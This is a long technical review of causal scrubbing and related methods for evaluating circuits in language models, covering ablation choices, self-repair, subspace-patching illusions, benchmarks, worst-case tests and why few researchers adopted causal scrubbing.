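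The published ACDC algorithm tests each edge once, and the number of edges grows at most with the square of the number of nodes. This doesn't fit Syed and colleagues' claim that the compute ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of nodes. ACDC took eight minutes on one NVIDIA A100 processor to find the nine-head IOI circuit, using a coarser graph that didn't separate queries, keys and values. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

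ACDC's thousands of tests produce a circuit, while causal scrubbing's runs evaluate an explanation that someone has already written, so these figures aren't directly comparable. A researcher who wanted to find a circuit and evaluate an explanation would have to run both methods.

### A shared benchmark

By 2025, researchers had many methods for finding circuits but no agreed way to compare them. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, a benchmark with four tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. It covers four language models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and one model trained to contain a known IOI circuit.

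Its check of faithfulness replaces everything outside a circuit *C* with activations from a fixed counterfactual prompt, then calculates

faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

where *N* is the full model, ∅ is the model with every component ablated, and *m* is a logit difference between the answers to the two prompts. This has the same form as the percentage of loss recovered, with the fully ablated model as the zero point.

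Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had been using faithfulness for two purposes, so they defined two scores. They calculate both from circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The first score is the area under the faithfulness curve, which rewards components that improve performance. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which penalises any departure from the model's behaviour. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.2, perhaps because it leaves out negative heads, does better on the first score but worse on the second. Neither score would show that a circuit omits both a helpful component and an equally harmful one.

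Attribution patching and methods that learn which components to keep did best at finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on the benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects also helped.

Another part of the benchmark uses interchange interventions to test what components represent. This is closer to what causal scrubbing tests, but researchers submit to it separately, so a high circuit score does not guarantee anything about features.

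The IOI task remains a common test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because of the existing research on the circuit. That research now complicates the evaluation of AI agents that do interpretability work, because an agent that reports the circuit's heads may be remembering them instead of discovering them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main types of head and wrongly credits the discovery to Anthropic.

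### Finer-grained circuits

Attention heads often have several functions, so some recent work divides models into smaller units. Anthropic's attribution graphs connect features instead of heads. The features come from transcoders, which are substitutes trained to imitate a model's MLPs using units that are easier to interpret. Each graph shows the estimated contribution of each feature to later ones on a particular prompt.

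Anthropic's researchers check such graphs by changing features in the real model and seeing whether its output changes as the graph predicts. The "Aunt Sally" experiment in Claude 3.5 Haiku was one such test. These interventions test particular links, whereas causal scrubbing would resample everything the graph leaves out.

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* also warns that a circuit built from transcoder features may partly reflect the transcoder, because the transcoder is a substitute for part of the model. The researchers avoided this by training small models in which most weights are zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. For each of 20 simple Python tasks, they then searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at 0.15.

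Their main check was mean ablation. They fixed every node outside the circuit at its average over the training data and confirmed that the model could still do the task. When they instead ablated only the circuit's nodes, performance dropped severely. At the same loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. The circuit that decides whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark has only 12 nodes and 9 edges.

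Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested, and it resembles the parenthesis checker in Redwood's study. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence for the proposed mechanism than a good score on the original task, because the circuit search did not optimise for behaviour on those inputs.

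OpenAI's researchers wrote that "some variant of causal scrubbing" would ultimately be needed for full confidence in their circuits. Mean ablation shows that the remaining nodes are enough for the task, but it doesn't test the descriptions of those nodes. The researchers examined three circuits by hand and tested their descriptions of the nodes with separate patching experiments. This work took about one researcher-day per circuit. The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability.

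*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies two complementary checks to each individual weight and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights are interpretable on their own, far more than in ordinary models. One reason to study single weights is that the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so an explanation that passes every test on one task may still describe only part of what the weight does.

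## Experiments on how ablation affects circuit scores

Causal scrubbing and related circuit methods replace activations and measure how much the model's performance drops, on the assumption that the drop reflects what the replaced part was doing. Experiments since 2023 suggest that the drop also depends on how the rest of the model responds and on which replacement values the experimenter chooses.

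### Later components compensate

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the self-repair they saw in GPT-2 small's backup heads. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation after ablating a whole attention layer, even in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the full explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text. They resampled one head at a time in seven models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-7B, using up to a million tokens per model. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without passing through later components. They defined

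self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit and its replacement adds nothing. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model is adding 0.3 more than it did before.

On the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, the model partly repaired the loss of many heads in the later layers. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

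Some of this repair comes from layer normalisation, which divides the final residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head that agreed with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges the logits that remain. If *S* and *S*′ are the divisors before and after the ablation,

change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

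If the original logit is 10, the ratio is 1.02 and the direct effect falls by 0.5, the logit falls by only 0.31. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, but they had to cap extreme values to get this figure and treated it as a rough guide.

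Other repair comes from components that normally cancel part of a head's contribution and cancel less when that contribution is removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on the indirect object task to GPT-2 small's two negative name movers. Rushing and Nanda found individual neurons that behave the same way. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. Different neurons did this on different prompts.

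Self-repair makes a component look less important than it is. Rushing and Nanda thought this was less serious for circuit discovery than it sounds, because the important components usually matter far more than the rest and would still stand out. Borderline components could be misclassified.

Rushing and Nanda used the same kind of replacement as causal scrubbing, but their finding applies only partly to it, because a component can compensate only for damage that reaches its input. If a hypothesis omits both a head and its backup, causal scrubbing runs both on an unrelated input, so the backup receives undamaged activations and contributes information about the wrong example. Components that the hypothesis includes can still compensate if they read from an omitted one, as can the final normalisation.

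Self-repair probably had little effect on Redwood's induction scores. The induction heads were in the last layer of a model without MLPs, so no later component could compensate for ablating them. Rushing and Nanda also reported, though only anecdotally, that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired.

### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues obtained the indirect object circuit's 87% score by mean-ablating whole heads separately at each token position. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeated the evaluation with small changes to this method. It also compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

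Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Resampling generally gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Ablating every token position, instead of sparing the positions named in the circuit, also lowered the score. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The combination closest to Wang and colleagues' claim, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%.

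The score also depended on whether researchers averaged the logit differences before calculating a percentage, or calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged those. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 6 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 5/7, or 71%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which also gave the lower score on the real data. The percentages for individual prompts varied widely, with a few outliers reaching tens of thousands of percent, so the average was good even though the circuit didn't match the model on many prompts.

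Miller and colleagues also explained an odd result from the ACDC study, in which the algorithm recovered two compiled circuits perfectly with zero ablation but did badly with corrupted inputs. One of the compiled models calculates the fraction of characters so far that are "x". An edge in its circuit carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the edge, but resampling replaces the positions with identical ones, so the edge can be left out.

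Conmy and colleagues had scored every run against the edges needed under zero ablation. Miller and colleagues instead scored the resampling runs against the edges needed under resampling, and they adapted the two older methods to work on edges. ACDC and both older methods then recovered both circuits perfectly. Miller and colleagues concluded that the ablation partly defines the task, and that a set of prompts alone does not determine a best circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore evaluates each circuit together with a stated rule for replacing everything outside it.

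Miller and colleagues did not test treeified models because of the number of paths, so their figures don't measure how much causal scrubbing scores vary. Causal scrubbing fixes one of these choices by always resampling, but its users still choose the dataset and the graph. The point about constant information applies directly to causal scrubbing, because anything that is the same for every input in the dataset survives every swap, and a hypothesis can therefore omit it without lowering its score.

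### Missing information and false information

Replacing an activation removes information about the current input and may insert information about another. Li and Janson call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. Spoofing can make the model process the input as if it were a different one. It can also give the model contradictory signals that did not occur in training, making later activations incoherent.

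To reduce spoofing, they proposed optimal ablation, which replaces an activation with whatever constant does the least damage on average:

*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises the average difference between the ablated model's predictions and the original model's

Gradient descent finds the constant. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage than the best constant. If an experimenter draws the replacement at random, the expected damage is the average of what each possible value would do if used every time, so at least one value must do no more damage than that average.

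Li and Janson compared methods on the indirect object task by ablating heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small one at a time. For the median component, optimal ablation did 17.7% as much damage as resampling, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. They attribute the other methods' extra damage entirely to spoofing, since the constant used in optimal ablation also contains no information about the input. On this account, more than four-fifths of the damage from resampling a typical component comes from false information.

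The choice of ablation method also made a large difference to the scores of whole circuits. With 1,000 edges, the best circuit Li and Janson found under optimal ablation departed from the model's predictions 88% less than the best one under resampling. Wang and colleagues' hand-made circuit also compared better with optimised circuits under optimal ablation. Under the other methods, optimised circuits with fewer edges did 84% to 85% better than it, while under optimal ablation the best circuit of the same size did only 29% better. Li and Janson took this as a sign that earlier methods had penalised a good circuit for spoofing. Fitting the constants to each circuit may also have narrowed the gap by improving the scores of weak circuits.

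An ablation that reduces performance less is not always a better measurement. Optimal ablation measures how well the model could perform without a component, which doesn't show whether the model normally uses it. In Redwood's example of a model with a fallback module, optimal ablation would favour a constant that switched on the fallback, because that preserves performance.

Spoofing is partly intended in causal scrubbing. If an activation is irrelevant under a hypothesis, but false information in it changes the answer, the hypothesis is wrong as stated. But the size of the loss is then a poor measure of how much useful information the activation held. Li and Janson didn't test hypotheses about features, so their percentages can't be used to correct a published causal scrubbing score.

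### Replacing part of an activation

A feature often occupies one direction in an activation rather than the whole activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find such a direction. The training searches for a direction along which replacing only that part of the activation changes the model's answer in the desired way.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argued that patching a subspace of activations can create a mechanism instead of finding one. Its example is a network that copies a number *x*. The three hidden units hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero, so the paper calls it dormant.

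When the network runs on 1, its hidden units are (1, 0, 1). Patching in the value from a run on 5, only along the direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the units to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch succeeds completely without changing the third unit, which normally carries the number.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. In the indirect object task, attention heads pass on whether the repeated name came first or second. They looked for a direction that encodes this, first in an MLP that had no significant role in Wang and colleagues' account, and then in the residual stream. They swapped activations between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. In the table, 0% means the right name keeps its full lead over the wrong one, and 100% means it loses all of it.

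| What they replaced | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction, minus the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model, but replacing only one direction in it removed almost half the lead. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero. They concluded that the patch had activated a dormant pathway. They accepted the direction in the residual stream as genuine, partly because it kept nearly all its effect in the same check.

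Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the word "illusion". They argued that activations naturally vary along directions that have no effect on the output of later weights, so a faithful direction can include a part with no effect. They also thought that changing 4.2% of answers was effectively a null result, since successful uses of DAS often change far more. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to the same task, and that three components that each removed half the lead would reliably change the answer.

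Wu and colleagues also applied the check to the small copying network. They calculated that even the third unit, which carries the number, fails, because removing the ignored part lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8. But the patching formula requires rescaling what remains of the direction to unit length, and their calculation omits this step. With rescaling, the output is 5 and the third unit passes, but so does the combination of the first two units. The check therefore doesn't distinguish the genuine direction from the dormant one in this network, and the example gives little support to either side.

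Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a more general explanation of why part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole. They prove that the effects of patching an activation's perpendicular parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching all of it. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. For the MLP above, the rest of the activation would contribute about −55%.

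The usual DAS objective scores larger effects as better, so training tends to select directions whose effect the rest of the activation counteracts. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen models at the last state before the output. With the usual objective, intervening on the learned direction moved the answer much further than changing the whole input did, and three times as far in one example from Qwen2.5-0.5B. When they changed only the objective, training the direction to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. This supports Makelov and colleagues' warning about large effects, but it doesn't mean that every excess comes from a dormant pathway.

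Causal scrubbing doesn't train directions, so its published results don't have this problem. In the parenthesis study, the researchers calculated the direction for the count from the head's own outputs. The problem would arise if someone rewrote the network's computation in terms of a learned direction and chose that direction because it scored well.

### Comparing circuits with random ones

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues tested six circuits from earlier studies. Two were compiled into small transformers, so their structure was known. The other four were the circuits for induction, indirect objects, choosing a later year and completing Python documentation. The strict tests asked three things:

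- **Equivalence.** On a random input, is the circuit about as likely to beat the full model as to lose to it? The test allowed the probability to differ from one half by up to 0.1.
- **Independence.** After removing the circuit, is the performance of what remains statistically unrelated to the original model's performance?
- **Minimality.** Does removing any edge in the circuit matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it?

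| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A pass on the first two tests is weak evidence, because it means only that the test didn't detect a difference, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often it would miss a real one. The failures are more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the later-year circuit and a fifth of those of the indirect object circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

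The circuits did much better when compared with random circuits. The indirect object and later-year circuits matched the model significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The other two outperformed random circuits containing 30% of the edges. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing an equally large random set of edges from outside that circuit. The circuits are therefore well-chosen parts of the model, though not complete or minimal descriptions of it.

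These tests concern edges, not features, and replace everything outside the circuit with activations from one altered prompt. They don't show that causal scrubbing would reject the same circuits. But the comparison with random circuits provides a reference point that Redwood's percentages mostly lack.

### Different circuits can pass the same test

If half of a circuit's edges can be removed without affecting its score, then at least two circuits get the same score. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that the problem can be more severe. Several circuits can reproduce a network's behaviour with no error, and one circuit can have several valid interpretations. The study also started with an algorithm and looked for a matching part of the network. Several algorithms achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and a single algorithm could match several subspaces equally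 well.

Some of this may reflect real redundancy, since a network with two copies of a mechanism may need only one. Causal scrubbing is stricter in some of these cases, and rejects a hypothesis that includes only one copy when the network averages two. But it gave perfect scores to two different explanations of the synthetic program that compares reciprocals.

Circuits can also vary between examples of the same task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) extracts a separate circuit for each example and measures how much the circuits overlap. Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks share many parts across examples, and removing the shared parts lowers accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size. But these circuits aren't specific to the task, because they consist largely of the same MLP blocks whatever the task. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons are specific to a task but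 change from one example to the next.

A single causal scrubbing hypothesis covers the whole dataset, so it includes the same components for every example. If the network uses different components for different examples, the hypothesis has to include every component that any example needs, or lose performance on some of the examples. The findings on overlap suggest that this problem could be more common with smaller units, though they don't measure how often it affects causal scrubbing hypotheses.

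### The worst cases

Garriga-Alonso, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later worked with uit de Bos to test how badly published circuits can fail (*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, 2024). For each of three tasks, they paired each of 1,000 ordinary prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones. For each pair, they replaced all activations outside the circuit with those from the corrupted prompt and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's.

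They then repeated the test with more closely matched pairs. For indirect objects, for example, the matched prompts had the same place and object and differed only in the names.

| Task | Average, any pairing | Worst, any pairing | Average, matched | Worst, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

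The later-year circuit performed best. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's. The other two circuits failed on ordinary prompts. In the worst case for the indirect-object circuit, Sean and Tiffany go to a house and Sean gives a basketball to someone. The model answers "Tiffany", but the circuit answers "them".

Many of the other bad cases involved a kiss or a necklace, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggested that romantic objects activate components outside the circuit. The answer "them" may also have come from the corrupted prompt, through the replaced components. In that prompt, Samuel and Adam go to a garden and Daniel gives a drink to someone, so "them" is a natural way to finish the sentence. The Python circuit made a similar mistake. Seven of its ten worst cases shared one corrupted prompt, and in most of those the circuit predicted "file", a name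 that appeared in the corrupted prompt but not in the original.

They also calculated how many samples it takes to bound the bad cases. With 1,282 independent pairs, the sample's 96th percentile has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 95th percentile. This doesn't bound the rarest failures, which could be much worse than anything in the sample.

The test with unrestricted pairs is close to causal scrubbing, which also lets an unimportant component run on any input in the dataset. It is simpler than a full scrub, because each run mixes only two prompts and the circuits make no claims about features. The test searches for the worst of the sampled pairs, whereas Redwood's proposed adversary would add structure to the hypothesis.

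### Does mixing 51 inputs make the test unfair?

The final test of the parenthesis checker could combine up to 51 strings in one run, which never happened in training. Part of the shortfall in the score might therefore come from combining strings rather than from errors in the explanation.

Rushing and Nanda warned that an ablation can produce a set of activations that no input could produce, with effects that are hard to interpret. Several of the experiments make this worry plausible. Normalisation is one way an ablation could have such effects. Outputs computed from many unrelated inputs may point in less similar directions than outputs from a single input. Their sum would then be shorter, and normalisation would scale it up more.

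Shi and colleagues found that, on the indirect object and later-year tasks, replacing every edge in the model did less damage than replacing only the edges in the circuit. Replacing every edge with activations from an altered prompt is equivalent to running the model on that prompt, whereas replacing only the circuit's edges mixes activations from two prompts. The effect disappeared with zero ablation, so this mixing is a likely cause, although Shi and colleagues attribute the effect more generally to artefacts of the dataset.

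The strongest evidence that mismatched inputs matter comes from comparing matched and unmatched pairs. On the indirect object task, letting the place and object differ raised the average divergence from 0.59 to 5.15, even though neither detail plays any part in the proposed mechanism. This doesn't show that the test is unfair. If changing the object outside the circuit changes the model's answer, the model may be using the object in a way that the circuit omits. The experiment can't distinguish this from mismatched inputs disrupting the model more generally.

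Mixing does not lower the score of an exactly correct and complete hypothesis, however many inputs the run combines, but it may lower the score of one that omits background correlations. In a real string of parentheses, for example, the depth changes by exactly one at each symbol, whereas a mixed run can contain a series of depths that no string could have. This is harmless if head 2.1 only detects a failed position, but it could matter if the earlier layers also pass on how the depths at neighbouring positions are related.

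In Redwood's experiments, drawing a separate string for each position raised the loss by 0.67. Correcting the description of head 0.0 removed 0.29 of that increase, or about 43%, even though each run still mixed just as many strings. The rest could come from other mistakes in the description, from the mixing, or from both.

Mixing in more inputs didn't always lower the score. In experiment 3c, extra draws raised it by diluting misleading signals, though this doesn't show that mixing is safe.

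Researchers could test the objection more directly by keeping a hypothesis fixed and changing only how many different inputs supply its permitted swaps. If loss rose steeply with more inputs, that would show that the independence of the draws matters, and researchers could then look for the correlation that the extra draws had broken. They could also scrub trained networks with known circuits, such as those in *InterpBench*, under the correct hypothesis. The hand-written programs passed this kind of test with zero loss, but they had no normalisation and no interference between features. If a trained network lost much of its performance under a correct description, the mixture would be the cause.

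## Who used causal scrubbing, and why few did

Redwood Research expected causal scrubbing to be a big part of its future interpretability work, but it gave up interpretability a few months after publishing the method. Few researchers elsewhere adopted causal scrubbing. The forum LessWrong lists only seven posts under its causal scrubbing tag, four of them Redwood Research's own. Some uses don't carry the tag. About 70 posts and comments link to the original post, but many are newsletters, reading lists and podcast transcripts, and others may mention the method without using it.

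### A low score for the indirect object circuit

One of the most informative results appeared in a forum comment. Alexandre Variengien had helped Wang and colleagues find a 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small, and he later applied causal scrubbing to it while working at Redwood.

Problems with testing this circuit had helped inspire causal scrubbing. In an early version of the work, the researchers ablated heads using averages over sentences from the same template. Every such sentence repeats a name, so the averages still showed that a name was repeated, though not which one. Ablating the induction and duplicate-token heads therefore seemed to do little harm.

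Like most of the induction hypotheses, Variengien's hypothesis specified routes through the model but not features. In each run, paths in the circuit received the original sentence, and all other paths received a sentence from the same template with random names.

Wang and colleagues had not studied the MLPs, so Variengien's first experiment let information pass through any MLP and restricted only the heads. The scrubbed model's average logit difference was 1.85, or 50% of the original. The second experiment also restricted the MLPs. For example, the name movers' keys and values could come only from the first layer's MLP at the positions of the two names. The average logit difference fell to 0.83, or 22% of the original.

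On this scale, 0% means that the model favours neither name on average, so these figures aren't comparable with percentages of loss recovered. A better comparison is the 87% that Wang and colleagues got by mean-ablating every head outside the circuit.

The results varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. Variengien used 100 sentences, so the uncertainty in each average is only about six points, too small to explain the gap from 87%. If the logit differences were roughly normally distributed, then with this spread the scrubbed model would have given the wrong name the higher logit in about a fifth of the sentences in the first experiment and more than a third in the second, compared with fewer than 1% for the full model. Variengien suspected that different names trigger different structures inside GPT-2 small.

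Variengien gave two reasons for the gap. One was that resampling does more damage here than mean ablation. The other was that causal scrubbing selects paths, while the earlier test selected whole heads. In that test, the name movers could still read the induction heads' correct output at the second mention of the subject, a route that is not in the circuit diagram and that causal scrubbing cuts off.

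The experiments by Miller and colleagues support the first reason. Their higher scores for ablating edges seem to conflict with the second reason. But causal scrubbing separates entire paths, which is stricter than separating edges, and they did not test separating paths.

Variengien concluded that the circuit was probably one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but that many other paths mattered and had no short description. The scores lowered Variengien's opinion of the explanation but did not seriously undermine the paper's claims. Shlegeris called the results mediocre, and may have had them in mind when later recalling "numbers like 20% and 50%".

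### Uses outside Redwood's main studies

Shlegeris wrote in a review of Redwood Research's post that there had not been much follow-up. Chan agreed with most of the review but replied that there had been some, and that people had used the method on many toy models with decent success.

Chan had checked published explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic and group composition (combining the elements of a mathematical group, such as rotations). The modular arithmetic results "held up quite well" when Chan tested them with a hand-written version of causal scrubbing. Chan gave no scores and didn't mention how well the group composition results held up.

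Chan's other example came from two challenges set by the researcher Stephen Casper. In each, Casper supplied a trained network, and participants had to find the function that had generated its training labels. According to Casper's *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023), one network was a small classifier of handwritten digits, and the other was a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers into two classes.

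Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both challenges. They included causal scrubbing tests in their final write-up on the image classifier, *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (2023). In the second part, they explained how the transformer assigns its labels but did not recover the original function, which they argued the network had never learned. Causal scrubbing suits an answer like this because it tests an account of what the network does, even if that differs from what its training labels called for.

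The largest planned use was REMIX, a month-long research programme that Redwood Research ran in the winter of 2022–23. Participants were to use causal scrubbing to state and test hypotheses explaining the behaviours of GPT-2 small, toy language models and models trained on algorithmic tasks. Redwood wanted to find out whether a larger group could do such research in parallel. By default, Redwood's staff directed the work, so REMIX is weak evidence of how many people would have chosen the method themselves.

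Chan also mentioned Jenner's research on abstractions of computations, which was still active at the time. It addresses similar questions but does not use causal scrubbing.

### Small models and algorithmic tasks

The better results came mostly from tiny models. It is less clear whether this was because the models were small or because their tasks were simple.

| Model | Behaviour explained | Outcome |
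|---|---|---|
| Small network trained on modular arithmetic | Its whole task | Held up "quite well"; no score given |
| Three-layer transformer trained on parentheses | Its whole task | 72% of loss recovered |
| Two-layer language model | Induction | 35% of loss recovered for the standard account, up to 91% for looser ones |
| GPT-2 small, with 12 layers | Identifying indirect objects | 50% or 22% of the logit difference |

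The parenthesis checker doesn't fit a simple trend, since it is small and performs only an algorithmic task, yet the scrubbed model had a higher loss than a constant guess. GPT-2 small shows that an algorithmic task isn't enough either. Wang and colleagues chose indirect object identification partly because it is well defined and easy to interpret, but GPT-2 small learned it along with everything else it needs to predict web text.

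Unpublished work by Greenblatt suggests that small size isn't enough when the task is ordinary text prediction. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (January 2026), Shlegeris and Greenblatt described an attempt to explain how language models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was". Greenblatt picked this behaviour because it accounts for a relatively large part of the models' loss, whereas many interpretability researchers pick behaviours that look easy to explain.

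Greenblatt rewrote the models as sums of terms. The simplest terms describe how single words affect the prediction, and later ones describe more complicated interactions. This revealed many small rules, such as attending slightly more to a word if it is capitalised. Greenblatt found no easy way to write them all down, and no obvious way to reproduce the models' statistics without training another model. This was not a causal scrubbing experiment, and Greenblatt wasn't sure the decomposition was at the right level of abstraction. Still, a method that rewards short explanations would probably work poorly on a mechanism made of so many small rules, even in a two-layer model.

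### Testing the reasons for low uptake

Shlegeris suggested in a review that causal scrubbing is "moderately annoying to implement". This was only a minor obstacle for small models. Redwood Research published pseudocode, Chan wrote a separate implementation, and the notebooks for Casper's challenges run without a graphics processor. Convenient software may have been harder to find early on, since Scheurer and colleagues were still using code in March 2023 that Redwood had supplied.

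For larger models, the compute required and the work of writing the hypothesis are more serious obstacles. A full hypothesis needs a feature for every important node, and researchers who only want to know which components matter can skip that work by using path patching or ACDC.

Shlegeris also thought that researchers have little incentive to get causal scrubbing working because it shows that their explanations are bad. Chan agreed that discouraging scores partly explained the low uptake. The indirect object circuit's score, for example, fell from 87% to 50% even with the MLPs unrestricted. OpenAI's researchers had a similar experience with their weight-sparse transformers.

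These cases fit Shlegeris's explanation, but they don't show what motivated anyone. Variengien and OpenAI's researchers both reported their unfavourable results, but researchers who tried the method, got low scores and published nothing would leave no record.

Shlegeris's remaining reason was that interpretability researchers don't focus much on checking whether their explanations are faithful. That description was fairer in 2022 than it is now, because researchers have since tested circuits against random ones, searched for the circuits' worst failures and built shared benchmarks. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* cites causal scrubbing but bases its tests on the simpler criteria used by Wang and colleagues and in the ACDC study. Much of this newer validation work tests components and edges without saying what they represent.

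Shlegeris added that Redwood had not persuaded many people that a low score meant an explanation was unfaithful in an important way. This explanation fits the record better, since Variengien, who worked at Redwood and had run the test, did not take scores of 50% or 22% as a strong reason to doubt the paper's claims.

### How high should the bar be?

Nanda had worried from the start that causal scrubbing might be too strict. In the December 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Nanda argued that an explanation can be useful if it covers an important part of a mechanism or gets the main idea right. Nanda also thought that some of the lost performance comes from clumsy ablations, which can change the scale of normalisation or disrupt pairs of heads whose effects normally cancel. Shlegeris saw no reason to blame the ablation when the explanation might be wrong.

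They disagreed even about induction heads. Shlegeris suggested that strict induction might explain less than 1% of what such heads do, which Nanda called "crazy low". Nanda asked how much of the loss would be recovered by replacing the heads with Python code that does strict induction. Shlegeris guessed 10% to 20%, which Greenblatt thought was about right based on the causal scrubbing results. The published score for the standard account was 35%. That test was more lenient in one respect, because it limited the information reaching the heads but still used their weights to do the calculation. The code would have to get the calculation right too.

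Greenblatt argued that explanations of large models should recover about 99% of the loss. By a rough estimate, an explanation that recovers less than 98% of GPT-4's performance, relative to a baseline that predicts from single words or pairs of words, does no better than GPT-3.5. Suppose the baseline has a loss of 8, a large model has a loss of 2.0 and an older model has a loss of 2.1. Replacing the large model with the older one would recover (8 − 2.1) / (8 − 2.0), or about 98%, of the loss. An explanation with the same score could therefore omit everything the large model had learned beyond the older one, including any new and dangerous abilities.

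Nanda found this compelling but thought most of the safety-relevant difference might come from a few crucial places where the better model gets the answer right. If so, an explanation could cover those places without reaching 99% overall. Nanda also said that mechanistic interpretability would look notably less promising if explanations really did need to reach 99%, because models seem to contain many simple rules that interact in complicated ways.

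Nanda cited, as a good current example, research on one attention head in GPT-2 small that lowers the probability of words already in the text. The explanation recovered 77% of the head's effect on ordinary text, but only 30% to 40% when the researchers made it more specific. Shlegeris replied that 30% to 40% was not a complete explanation and that the required standard might be "many nines of reliability".

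The modular arithmetic check suggests that an explanation can do well under causal scrubbing, at least for a toy model. None of the language model explanations in these studies came close to Greenblatt's standard. Whether that standard is too high depends on what the explanation is for. Ruling out hidden deception requires knowing what the unexplained part does, which may not be necessary for finding one harmful feature.

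### Overlap with causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues had developed interchange interventions before Redwood Research published causal scrubbing, and one critic asked whether Redwood had duplicated their work. A member of the Redwood team replied that the researchers knew the work well and considered it importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it in their forum post. They hoped to correct this in a forthcoming arXiv paper. That paper seems not to have appeared, and Redwood still asks readers to cite the forum post.

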